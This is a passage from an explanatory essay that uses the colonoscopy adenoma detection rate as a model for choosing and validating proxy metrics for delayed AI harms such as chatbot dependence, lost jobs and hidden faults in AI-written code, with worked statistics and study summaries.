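# Choosing, validating and protecting proxy safety metrics for AI harms that appear years later

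## The adenoma detection rate and why it stands in for cancer

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of a doctor's eligible colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma that a pathologist confirms. An adenoma is a benign growth in the bowel that can develop into cancer over years. Gastroenterologists use the ADR as their main measure of how well a colleague examines the bowel, because the cancers that follow a poor examination appear too late and too rarely to be used to assess doctors. Developers and regulators of AI systems face a similar problem with harms that become visible only months or years after release, and they can learn from the more than twenty years of experience with the ADR as a stand-in for cancer.

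### From adenoma to cancer

Colorectal cancer is the second leading cause of cancer death in the United States, according to *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* (Rex, 2023). Most cases begin as a polyp, a small growth on the inner lining of the large bowel. A polyp is called an adenoma when its gland cells have begun to multiply abnormally. As an adenoma grows, its cells tend to become more disordered. In a minority of cases they eventually break through the lining into the bowel wall, and the growth is then a cancer. *Evaluating quality indicators in colorectal cancer screening via fecal immunochemical tests* estimates that roughly 70% of colorectal cancers without an inherited cause develop this way. The others start from a different kind of growth, the sessile serrated lesion, which the adenoma detection rate doesn't count.

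Colonoscopy interrupts this process. The patient empties the bowel with a laxative, and the doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining. If the doctor sees a polyp, they can usually cut it out through the same tube and send it to a pathologist, who identifies it under a microscope. The examination therefore prevents disease as well as looking for it, though how much it prevents is less certain than doctors once thought. Dilly and Kahi (2019), in *Does Increased Adenoma Detection Reduce the Risk of Colorectal Cancer*, cite early estimates that removing adenomas cut the incidence of colorectal cancer by about 80%, and note that later studies gave weaker results.

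A patient whose bowel looks clear may not return for ten years, and a cancer can appear in that time. A post-colonoscopy cancer is a colorectal cancer that doctors diagnose after a colonoscopy that found none. If it appears before the next scheduled examination, they call it an interval cancer. *Development and validation of a prediction model for adenoma detection* lists three suggested causes: the doctor missed a growth, the doctor removed one incompletely, or a new cancer developed after the examination. Misses account for an estimated 50–60% of cases. Dilly and Kahi cite two further small studies, which traced 86% of 147 such cancers and 71% of 58 to a failing in the procedure or its follow-up. If those figures are roughly right, most post-colonoscopy cancers reflect the quality of the procedure or follow-up, and it makes sense to ask who was responsible for that work.

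### What the rate counts

Suppose a doctor performs 200 eligible colonoscopies and, in 60 of them, removes at least one growth that a pathologist confirms is an adenoma. The doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) is 60 divided by 200, or 30%. The rate counts patients, so a patient with five adenomas adds as much to it as a patient with one. Other kinds of polyp don't count.

A doctor's ADR can fall well short of prevalence, which is the share of patients who have an adenoma, whether or not anyone sees it. If 40% of those 200 patients had adenomas, a doctor with an ADR of 30% would have found at least one in 60 of the 80 affected patients and sent the other 20 home with every adenoma still in place. The doctor would have no way of knowing which 20. The rate also wouldn't show how many adenomas remained in the 60, because a patient counts toward it once the doctor finds one.

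### Where it came from

Colonoscopes came into wide use around 1970, but doctors did not begin to notice how much their results differed until the mid to late 1990s. Rex attributes the delay to people being aware only of what they perceive. A doctor who overlooks a third of the adenomas sees no sign that anything went wrong and can sincerely believe the work was excellent.

Rex, Cutler and colleagues (1997), in *Colonoscopic miss rates of adenomas determined by back-to-back colonoscopies*, estimated how many adenomas a colonoscopy misses by giving 183 patients two on the same day. They chose at random whether the same doctor or a different one did the second. The first examination missed 24% of all adenomas, counting as a miss any adenoma found only in the second. The miss rate fell with size, from 27% for adenomas of 5 millimetres or less to 13% for those of 6 to 9 millimetres and 6% for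 those of a centimetre or more. The real figures were probably somewhat higher, because adenomas missed by both examinations were not counted. *Navigating the Terrain of Post‐Polypectomy Surveillance*, a 2026 review, cites a similar pooled miss rate of 26% from 43 studies of the same design.

Rex and colleagues concluded in 1997 that colonoscopes needed to improve. But their data also showed that miss rates varied widely between doctors, and Rex recalls that this quickly led other doctors to worry that some of them were working carelessly or too fast.

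Clinics can't routinely repeat every colonoscopy, so the profession needed a measure they could calculate from examinations they were already doing. The US Multi-Society Task Force on Colorectal Cancer, a joint panel of specialists, proposed the ADR in *Quality in the technical performance of colonoscopy* (Rex, Bond and colleagues, 2002), as part of the first comprehensive set of quality indicators for colonoscopy. The measure covered patients aged 50 or over and excluded those with a positive stool test, an inflammatory bowel disease or an inherited tendency to form polyps, because their odds of having an adenoma differ from other patients' odds. The targets were at least 20% overall, 25% in men and 15% in women.

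The task force based those numbers on prevalence. It looked at how often doctors had found adenomas in the available studies of screening colonoscopy, and set the target just below the average. Rex described the target in those terms when he urged doctors to check whether their own rates "match or exceed a general prevalence figure", according to MDedge, a medical news service. Because the figure came from colonoscopies, it left out any adenomas the doctors in those studies had missed.

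This derivation did not involve cancer. Looking back, Rex describes the 2002 proposal as resting on an "unproven consideration", that improving the weakest doctors' performance would do the most good. The task force also wanted to avoid a target that nearly every doctor would miss. These are reasonable grounds for a management target, but they are not evidence that patients of a doctor with an ADR of 22% fare better than patients of a doctor at 18%. The link to cancer was plausible but went untested for eight years, until cancer records in Poland provided the first such evidence in 2010. The US minimum has since risen to 35%.

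### Why not count the cancers?

The obvious alternative is to grade each doctor by the number of patients who later develop cancer. Arithmetic rules it out. GI & Hepatology News, in *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* (2026), reported on a Dutch screening programme with 4.42 post-colonoscopy cancers per 10,000 person-years, a person-year being one patient followed for one year. A doctor who examines 500 patients, all of whom someone then follows for five years, accumulates 2,500 person-years. The expected number of cancers is

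2,500 × 4.42 / 10,000 ≈ 1.1.

The expected number is so small that chance affects a doctor's count more than skill does. If the cancers occur independently of one another, a doctor at the average rate has about a 33% chance of seeing none in those five years and about a 30% chance of seeing two or more. A doctor whose patients run double the average risk expects 2.2 cancers, but still has a 35% chance of seeing one or none. A hospital that investigated every doctor whose patients had two or more cancers would investigate nearly a third of its average doctors and miss about a third of those whose patients run double the risk.

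The Dutch totals suggest the same thing. The programme recorded 1,013 cancers after 420,356 colonoscopies by 521 doctors, or just under two cancers per doctor over ten years. These patients were at comparatively high risk, because people in that programme have a colonoscopy only after a positive stool test. In a Polish study that Dilly and Kahi cite, 168 interval cancers appeared in 895,916 person-years, less than half the Dutch rate. At the Polish rate, the doctor with 500 patients would expect about half a cancer.

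The ADR has no such shortage of events. For a rate of 30% measured over 200 examinations, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, which is wide but narrow enough to distinguish a doctor at 30% from one at 15%. A doctor who performs 500 colonoscopies a year reaches 200 in about five months. By the time the cancers appeared, the same doctor might have changed technique, moved or retired. Dilly and Kahi point out that many doctors never hear of these cancers, since the patient may go to another hospital years later. So even a doctor who improves a great deal is unlikely to notice any benefit, which appears only when someone combines the results for many doctors' patients.

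### Predicting a harm and preventing it

The ADR is a proxy metric, a quantity that people measure now and use in place of an outcome they cannot observe in time. The true outcome is the harm that the proxy is meant to predict, here post-colonoscopy cancer. A precursor is an early, observable condition on the causal path to that outcome. The adenoma is the precursor, and the ADR measures how often a doctor finds one, so it describes the doctor's work more than the disease. In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is an early measure that researchers use in a trial in place of the outcome that matters to patients. For example, a trial might compare two bowel-cleansing drinks by the number of adenomas doctors then find, without waiting for cancers.

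A proxy can be useful in two different ways. A worse score can predict more of the harm, and improving the score can reduce the harm. A patient choosing a doctor needs only the first to be true, but a regulator who orders every doctor to raise the score is relying on the second.

Withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends drawing the colonoscope back through the bowel, has worked better as a predictor of detection than as a way to improve it. In the 1997 study, the two doctors with the lowest miss rates spent about eight minutes on withdrawal in a normal bowel, and the 2002 task force recommended an average of six to ten minutes on that thin evidence. In 2006 a study of doctors in Rockford, Illinois, found that withdrawal time correlated closely with the ADR. But Rex reports that detection did not consistently improve when researchers had doctors slow down. Presumably the careful doctors were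 slow because they inspected every fold, and a doctor can spend eight minutes without doing that.

The same doubt applies to the ADR. If doctors with high rates do have fewer cancers among their patients, one explanation is that they remove more adenomas, some of which would have become cancers. Another is that the extra adenomas are mostly tiny and harmless, but finding them is a sign of a thorough search, which also turns up the few dangerous growths. Dilly and Kahi lean towards the second explanation for the smallest growths. They accept that the vast majority of these will never become cancers, and regard the effort of finding and removing them as a marker of a more thorough examination. In a more sceptical commentary, LebensBlicke (2023), a German foundation for the early detection of bowel cancer, writes that once more than two-thirds of patients turn out to have an adenoma, usually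 a small one, finding still more of them "may not be the key to success".

A correlation between doctors' detection rates and their patients' cancers fits either account, but the practical difference between them is large. If removing adenomas is what prevents cancer, any method of finding more of them should help. But if the protection comes from searching thoroughly, a doctor could raise their rate from 30% to 40% by finding a tiny adenoma in 20 more patients out of 200, search no more carefully for anything else, and leave the risk of cancer about the same.

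### The AI problem

The feared late harm from companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend, is that some users end up lastingly isolated or in treatment for depression. Companion apps already have tens of millions of users, and evidence on their psychological effects is at an early stage, according to a summary of an international scientific assessment in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The existing experiments are short. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the fourteen-day group, and the difference was still there two weeks after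 the break ended. By then that group also felt more competent and more autonomous, though they had not at the end of the break, and the researchers suggest that some effects may take longer than two weeks to develop. The study lasted five weeks, so it cannot show whether continued use leads to isolation after three years, and a developer who waited three years to find out would by then be selling a different model.

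So developers measure something else, such as how the model replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test for "emotional reliance", which checks whether the model's replies break the company's rules against encouraging unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The score is the share of replies that comply, and it rose from 0.507 for the August 2025 version of the model to 0.976 for the October version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) used a harder version of the test, in which simulated users try to draw the model into bad replies over a long conversation. The new model scored 0.961 and its predecessor 0.989, which OpenAI did not count as a significant decline. OpenAI builds these tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It published both sets of scores without any figures on how users fared afterwards.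 The link between the emotional-reliance score and lasting isolation is plausible but untested, roughly as the ADR's link to cancer was in 2002.

The ADR also differs from the emotional-reliance score because it measures how well the doctor inspects, not the condition of the bowel. One patient's clean-looking bowel doesn't show that the doctor is skilled. The emotional-reliance score, like most AI safety scores, measures the model being inspected, not how well it was tested. For example, OpenAI had no emotional-reliance test when it launched the August 2025 model. It found the 0.507 score only when it later ran the new test on that model, so until then the weakness was in the product without appearing in any score.

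A result near 1 can therefore mean that the model has little wrong with it or that the testers searched poorly, just as a colonoscopy report with no adenomas can mean that the bowel is healthy or that the doctor hurried. The ADR helps to distinguish between these explanations for doctors. Each doctor examines hundreds of patients from a population in which adenomas are common, so a low rate suggests that the doctor is missing some. An AI tester may examine only a handful of models in a year, and nobody knows how many of those models have the fault.

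## Defining the delayed AI harm that a metric must predict

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is meant to predict a well-defined outcome, colorectal cancer after a clear colonoscopy. A pathologist can confirm the cancer, a registry can record the date, and researchers can check the patient's earlier colonoscopy results. "Emotional dependence" and "lost jobs" are much vaguer. One team might assess a chatbot by counting users who feel sad when they log off, and another by counting users who have stopped seeing their friends, and they could reach opposite conclusions about its safety. Before choosing a metric, a developer or regulator needs to write down the true outcome: who might suffer the harm, what event counts, within what time, compared with what alternative, and where someone would record it.

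AI researchers have often started with the measure instead. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. About 57% assessed the model and 43% its output, while only 25% assessed how people interact with that output (some covered more than one). Many had little connection to where people experience the harm. The review separates a hazard, a condition that makes harm possible, from the harm itself. A chatbot that discourages its users from seeing friends is a hazard, which OpenAI's emotional-reliance score measures. The harm occurs when a user loses those friends.

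### What to write down

The specification has to name a population because an average can conceal harm to a small group. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how reports to a US database of vaccine side effects helped doctors discover heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. The discovery led to a warning and an adjusted dosage for the most affected group, males aged 12 to 17. The risk would have looked much smaller if averaged over everyone vaccinated. People who don't use the AI system may also be at risk. For example, friends lose company when someone gives up evenings with them to talk to a chatbot.

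The event should be a harm that an outsider could confirm. Attachment to a chatbot, for example, may lead to harm without being harmful itself, since people also grow attached to friends who are good for them. A study with a short time limit may record the benefits and miss the harms, but over many years users will switch between models, making it hard to attribute a late event to any one of them.

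Whether an AI companion seems to help or harm its users can depend on what it is compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with another person, although the people texting each other had met briefly beforehand. The same chatbot could therefore help someone who would otherwise watch videos but harm someone who would otherwise text a friend. Comparing users only with their own earlier selves is even less reliable, because loneliness can fall for other reasons. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), it also fell in the control group, possibly because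 participants took the daily check-ins as a sign that someone cared.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose dividing people's performance on a harmful task with AI by their performance with ordinary tools such as a search engine. If people complete 20% of the task with ordinary tools and 30% with AI, the ratio is 1.5. Testing the AI's answers alone can't produce this ratio, because it doesn't measure what people could have done without AI.

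The specification should also identify who will record the event. Medical and insurance records cover treatment for depression, but no one routinely records when a person stops seeing friends. If existing records don't include the outcome, someone has to start collecting data on it before the harm is expected to appear.

### Why harm appears late

The reason for the delay affects what kind of study could detect the harm. Some harms accumulate in a person, as an adenoma grows, and researchers have to follow people for longer to see them. Others accumulate across society without an injury that any one person could identify, and they show up only in population statistics. A rare harm may occur on the first day of use, but researchers need a very large number of users to distinguish it from chance. A harm can also remain hidden until something triggers it, in which case years of uneventful use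 are weak evidence of safety.

Several of these reasons can apply at once. Post-colonoscopy cancer, for instance, is both slow and rare.

### Dependence on a chatbot

Loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI and emotional dependence on chatbots are leading candidates for harms that accumulate in the person. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or open topics. Questionnaires covered loneliness, socialising, problematic use and emotional dependence, defined as distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

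People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so people whose lives were getting worse may have talked more. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole study. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

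Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to isolating a cause by varying the chatbot's manner. They altered the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, to make versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and confiding. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each for short conversations every weekday over four weeks. People with the warmer versions reported 6 points more sadness on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. Users at first rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session.

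About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one. The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimate for emotional health is precise enough that an average effect larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation is unlikely, at least within a month. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment, but it did not find that attachment had led to harm.

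Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for longer. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more involved with chatbots at that point spent less time with people in person, and users who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Both links were modest. For the intensity of chatbot use, multiplying them gives

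−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02,

so a user one standard deviation more involved than average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only in the later survey, so they couldn't establish which change came first. Heavy users were also less likely to take part again, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for their absence.

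A study in which Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI also hints that the effect accumulates. The drop in loneliness relative to the control group was larger for people who had held an account for longer, but it didn't depend on how much time they usually spent on AI each day. However, long-standing users may differ from newer ones in other ways.

Surveys have not established whether using AI companions makes people lonelier or lonelier people turn to AI. In November 2026 Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell which caused the other (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites evidence of benefit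 from a six-week study, in which students with a wellness-oriented companion app had better well-being than students without it.

Attachment to chatbots is therefore an established effect, and lasting isolation or depression as a result of it is still a fear. The feared causal path, with the earliest observable precursor in bold, is:

relationship-seeking replies → **attachment to the chatbot** → less time with other people → lasting isolation or depression

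### Jobs that employers never create

A graduate who applies for forty jobs and gets none cannot know whether a company would have advertised another if it hadn't bought an AI system. This harm accumulates across society, and nobody can list its victims. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to employers not hiring people, rather than to layoffs, and suggests AI as a possible cause.

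The figure of 1.5 million is only as reliable as the trend behind it. Hiring could also have slowed because interest rates rose or companies overhired during the pandemic, and a trend line can't separate those causes from AI. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, instead compares occupations that use AI heavily with occupations that use it less, before and after the arrival of ChatGPT. It uses records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, matched to 321 occupations. Up to 2025, it found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the heavy-use occupations, concentrated among the lowest paid.

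Their comparison copes better with rising interest rates, provided these affected both groups of occupations about equally. By the same logic, it would miss any effect of AI that reduced hiring equally in both. The weakness in white-collar hiring is real, then, but AI's part in it is unproven. The suspected path is:

companies adopt AI → existing staff cover more of the work → **fewer vacancies in the occupations that use AI most** → fewer people start careers → lasting loss of income and skill

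The precursor is a shortfall in job vacancies against an expected number. It is visible only across many employers, so an inspector can't find it by visiting one company. It also can't serve as a score for a particular AI model, because the companies involved use many different models.

### Deaths among chatbot users

The most serious fear about chatbots is that they contribute to suicides, which are rare. Kirk and colleagues cite lawsuits over the deaths of young users and reports of mental-health crises among other users, but also research in which a chatbot eased suicidal thoughts. Chatbots could therefore contribute to some deaths and prevent others, and court cases can't show which effect is larger.

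Trials can't show whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide either. The US suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year, roughly a third of the rate of post-colonoscopy cancer in the Dutch screening programme. The four-week British trial had 2,028 participants, or about 156 person-years, so the expected number of suicides at the US rate is 0.02. Even among a million users followed for a year, the expected number is only about 140, and chance alone would often move it up or down by 12. If chatbots raised the risk by a tenth, there would be 14 extra deaths, which researchers could hardly distinguish from chance.

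The deaths are real, but nobody has established whether chatbots raise or lower the overall rate. A plausible path to harm is:

a user in distress confides in a chatbot → **the user mentions suicidal thoughts and the chatbot responds badly** → the user does not get help → suicide attempt

Conversations of this kind are more common than deaths, and a trained reader can recognise them, so a developer could count them. The count would miss users who never mentioned such thoughts to the chatbot.

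### Faults in AI-written code

Software faults often stay hidden until something triggers them. The Log4Shell flaw entered Log4j, a widely used free software package, in 2013. It did no known damage for years, because an attacker had to send a particular kind of text to trigger it. When it became public in December 2021, companies around the world had to search their systems for it quickly. People wrote that code, but an AI model writing code can make the same kind of mistake, and it could also stay hidden for years.

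Such delayed harm is well established for software in general. The specific fear about AI is that its code contains more hidden faults than people would have written for the same task, or that programmers check it less carefully. Weidinger and colleagues suggest another possibility, that AI-written code works but its users often misunderstand it and apply it wrongly. Testing whether the code runs would not reveal the problem, and they suggest also testing how easily people can read it. The path is:

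an AI model writes faulty code → **the fault sits in the program** → a reviewer misses it → an unusual input or an attacker triggers it → failure, theft or injury

Of the four candidates, this is the closest to an adenoma, because the fault has a specific location, an expert can confirm it, and someone can remove it before it does damage. Programmers also keep a history of who changed each line and when, so an investigator can often date a fault exactly. This history is less useful for studying AI if programmers don't mark which lines an AI model wrote.

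### When nobody knows of a precursor

The ADR exists only because doctors know of a precursor to look for, so a developer can't build a similar metric for an AI harm with no known precursor. The developer can still log usage, test the system's safeguards and watch for the harm itself, but none of these detects an early stage of the harm. Usage is an unreliable substitute, though an especially tempting one because companies already have the data. Time spent on AI each day went with worse outcomes in the OpenAI and MIT study, but made no difference to how much people benefited from giving up AI in the study by Zhao and colleagues. It may be a sign of exposure or of existing loneliness, depending on the user.

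A measure can predict a harm without being a precursor to it. In the OpenAI and MIT study, people's loneliness at the start strongly predicted their loneliness at the end. A developer could use starting loneliness to identify vulnerable users, but it describes them before the chatbot has affected them, so it isn't a step between chatbot use and harm.

### The companion-chatbot example

Suppose a company is about to release a companion chatbot and wants early warning of lasting isolation or depression among its users. A specification might read as follows.

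| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults who talk to the chatbot on at least ten days in their first month, and who are neither isolated nor in treatment for depression when they start |
| Event | Isolation, meaning a score below 12 out of 30 on the Lubben scale at both 30 and 36 months; or a new course of treatment for depression |
| Time | Three years from the first conversation |
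| Alternative | Similar adults who do not use a companion chatbot but are free to do anything else |
| Record | Surveys for isolation; medical or insurance records for treatment |

The Lubben scale consists of six questions about how many relatives and friends a person sees, can confide in and can ask for help. A score below 12 usually indicates a risk of isolation. Kirk and colleagues used the scale in their trial. It measures actual contacts, whereas a loneliness scale measures how people feel about them. Requiring two low scores six months apart excludes people who have only had a bad month.

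The company should keep following users who stop using the chatbot, since they may have stopped because it harmed them. It starts with people who are not yet isolated so that each case of isolation it records is new. But people who are already isolated may have the most to gain or lose from a companion chatbot, so the company would need to follow them separately. It would also need another specification for teenagers.

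Treatment for depression is easy to find in records but hard to interpret as an outcome, because the count rises when a chatbot persuades a depressed user to see a doctor and falls when it keeps the user away from doctors. The company should therefore report isolation and treatment separately as well as together.

The specification also needs to state the smallest increase in harm that matters, because this determines the size of the study. Suppose 4% of the comparison group would have one of these events within three years, and the company wants to detect a rise to 5% among users. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that safety studies have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, because missing a harm is worse than a false alarm. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, that takes

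(1.96 + 1.645)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.01² ≈ 11,200

people in each group. If only 37% remained to the end, as in the Character.AI study, the company would have to enrol about 30,000 in each. This is feasible for a product with millions of users, but the result would still arrive three years late.

The causal path runs from relationship-seeking replies through attachment and lost company to isolation or depression. The evidence is better for the early steps than for the end. The British trial supports the step from replies to attachment. The evidence for lost company comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that people who gave up AI for two weeks saw others in person more often. Most of those people used AI for practical tasks, however, so the result may not carry over to AI companions. Isolation may also lead people to turn to the chatbot and become more isolated.

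Some of the harm might stay hidden until the company changes or withdraws the chatbot. In the British trial, sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) suggests that the effects of such disruptions may vary with the kind of change and the product's design. The company should record the date of every major change so that researchers can look for a rise in events afterwards.

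The company has three candidate early measures, taken from different points on the path. The graded-conversation score comes from the start, before the product is released and any real person has used it. Like OpenAI's emotional-reliance score, it is the share of the chatbot's replies to simulated users that comply with rules against encouraging dependence.

The dependence questionnaire measures attachment. Three months after their first conversation, users answer questions like those in the OpenAI and MIT study, about whether they feel distressed when apart from the chatbot and whether they feel they need it. The company reports the share who score 3 or more on the five-point scale. An average would be less informative because most people score near the bottom. Participants in that study averaged 1.45 after one week.

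The change in time spent with other people comes closest to the outcome. Users report how many hours they spent with others in person in the week before they start using the chatbot and again in a week three months later, and the comparison group does the same. If users go from 12 hours to 10 while the comparison group goes from 12 to 11.5, the estimated effect is a loss of 1.5 hours a week. The company would have to ask people for these figures, since its logs record only the time they spend with the chatbot.

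## Choosing among candidate metrics

The companion-chatbot company has three candidate measures, fewer than gastroenterologists had. Rex ranks seven ways to measure how well a doctor detects adenomas by how directly each relates to preventing cancer. The profession adopted the sixth, the adenoma detection rate (ADR).

| Measure | What it records | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Post-colonoscopy cancer rate | Cancers that appear after an examination that found none | Too few per doctor, and years late |
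| 2. Advanced adenoma miss rate | Share of advanced adenomas that the doctor overlooks | Every patient needs a second colonoscopy |
| 3. Adenoma miss rate | Share of all adenomas that the doctor overlooks | Every patient needs a second colonoscopy |
| 4. Advanced adenoma detection rate | Share of patients in whom the doctor finds an advanced adenoma | Doctors and pathologists disagree about which adenomas are advanced |
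| 5. Adenomas per colonoscopy | Average number of adenomas found per examination | A pathologist must confirm every growth |
| 6. Adenoma detection rate | Share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma | Further adenomas in the same patient don't count |
| 7. Polyp detection rate | Share of patients in whom the doctor finds any polyp | Doctors can raise it by removing harmless polyps |

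An advanced adenoma is one that is large or looks especially abnormal under the microscope, which makes it more likely to become cancer.

### Why doctors chose the sixth measure

Rex names three considerations: clinical relevance, feasibility, and resistance to gaming. Gaming a metric means raising it without improving what it stands for. The measures at the top of the list are the most relevant, but the difficulties in the table rule out the first three for routine use.

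The advanced adenoma detection rate needs only one colonoscopy, but it depends heavily on judgement. Doctors estimate size by eye, and recording a 9-millimetre growth as 10 millimetres can get an ordinary adenoma classified as advanced. Pathologists often disagree about the other features that make an adenoma advanced.

The polyp detection rate is the easiest to collect because it doesn't require a pathologist's report. It correlates well with the adenoma detection rate (ADR) in past records, but the doctors in those records weren't being graded on it. A doctor who was could raise their rate by removing tiny hyperplastic polyps, which are very common at the lower end of the bowel and which most specialists consider harmless. A correlation measured before a metric became a target is therefore weak evidence of how the metric will behave afterwards.

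The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is harder to inflate because a pathologist decides what counts, and pathologists reliably distinguish adenomas from other polyps. It also covers the whole bowel, so a doctor gains nothing by misreporting where a growth was. Its main drawback is that staff usually have to enter the pathologist's results by hand. A doctor could also find one adenoma and then stop looking carefully, though Rex knows of only one clear instance.

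### Counting every adenoma

Suppose two doctors each find adenomas in 60 of 200 patients, but one removes 60 adenomas in total and the other removes 120. Both have an ADR of 30%, but their adenomas per colonoscopy are 0.3 and 0.6. Measuring adenomas per colonoscopy gives doctors a reason to keep looking after they find the first one, and Rex considers it the main alternative to the ADR. He suggests that doctors who average below about 0.6 need corrective work, a threshold that roughly matches the minimum ADR at the time, 25%. The doctors best at finding adenomas average well over 1.

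His objections are mostly practical. Doctors might put each growth in a separate bottle so that the pathologist can confirm it, which would raise costs. It is also unclear how much better the count would predict cancer.

MacKenzie, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Which is the better polyp detection metric*, used a simulation to estimate how much more accurately adenomas per colonoscopy measures doctors' ability than the adenoma detection rate (ADR) does. They simulated doctors, each with a fixed chance of spotting any given adenoma, and patients modelled on New Hampshire's colonoscopy registry. With 200 examinations per doctor, the correlation with doctors' true ability was 0.83 for adenomas per colonoscopy and 0.80 for the ADR.

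Statistical adjustment improved the correlations more than changing the metric did. In a simulated year of the registry, when many doctors performed few examinations, the correlations were 0.77 for the count and 0.73 for the ADR. They rose to 0.89 and 0.88 after MacKenzie and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for examination, and moved the rates of low-volume doctors towards the average. The simulation can't show which metric better predicts cancer, and a study of real patients to settle that would take more than a decade. On this evidence the count is slightly more accurate, but the gain hardly justifies the extra pathology unless doctors are stopping after the first adenoma.

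### How precise is the rate?

Precision deserves to be a fourth criterion, because chance affects any rate measured on a limited number of patients. For a rate *p* measured over *n* examinations, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a doctor with an ADR of 25% over 200 examinations, this gives

0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.25 ± 0.06,

or about 19% to 31%. A hospital with a minimum of 30% couldn't be confident that this doctor was below it. Halving the margin would take four times as many examinations.

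Which patients are eligible also affects precision. On average, 56% of the examinations in the New Hampshire simulation were for screening. If only those counted, a doctor with 200 examinations would have about 112 eligible ones, and the margin would grow to eight percentage points. Rex therefore sees a case for including patients with symptoms and patients under surveillance because of earlier growths. But surveillance patients have ADRs 7 to 12 points higher than screening patients, so a doctor's rate could change with the mix of patients. Rex reports that the overall average is usually close to the screening rate.

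Detecting an improvement is harder than measuring a rate. MacKenzie and colleagues calculate that if a doctor's true ADR rises from 26% to 36%, comparing 200 examinations before the change with 200 after has a 61% chance of detecting it. With 50 before and 50 after, the chance is 20%. Using adenomas per colonoscopy instead raises the chance to 69% with 200 before and 200 after, but this calculation assumes that adenomas are scattered randomly among patients. If they were, a doctor averaging 0.6 adenomas per colonoscopy would have an ADR of about 45%, rather than the 25% seen in practice. Adenomas evidently cluster in some patients, which makes the count noisier than the calculation assumes, so its advantage over ADR is probably smaller.

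AI testers can easily give one model thousands of prompts and measure its score precisely, but they need many models to learn whether one metric predicts another. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared safety benchmarks (scored sets of test tasks) for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour also tended to complete more harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

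### When one metric needs a partner

The sessile serrated lesion, the precursor that the ADR leaves out, is a type of growth called a serrated polyp. Doctors easily overlook these polyps because they are flat, with indistinct colour and edges.

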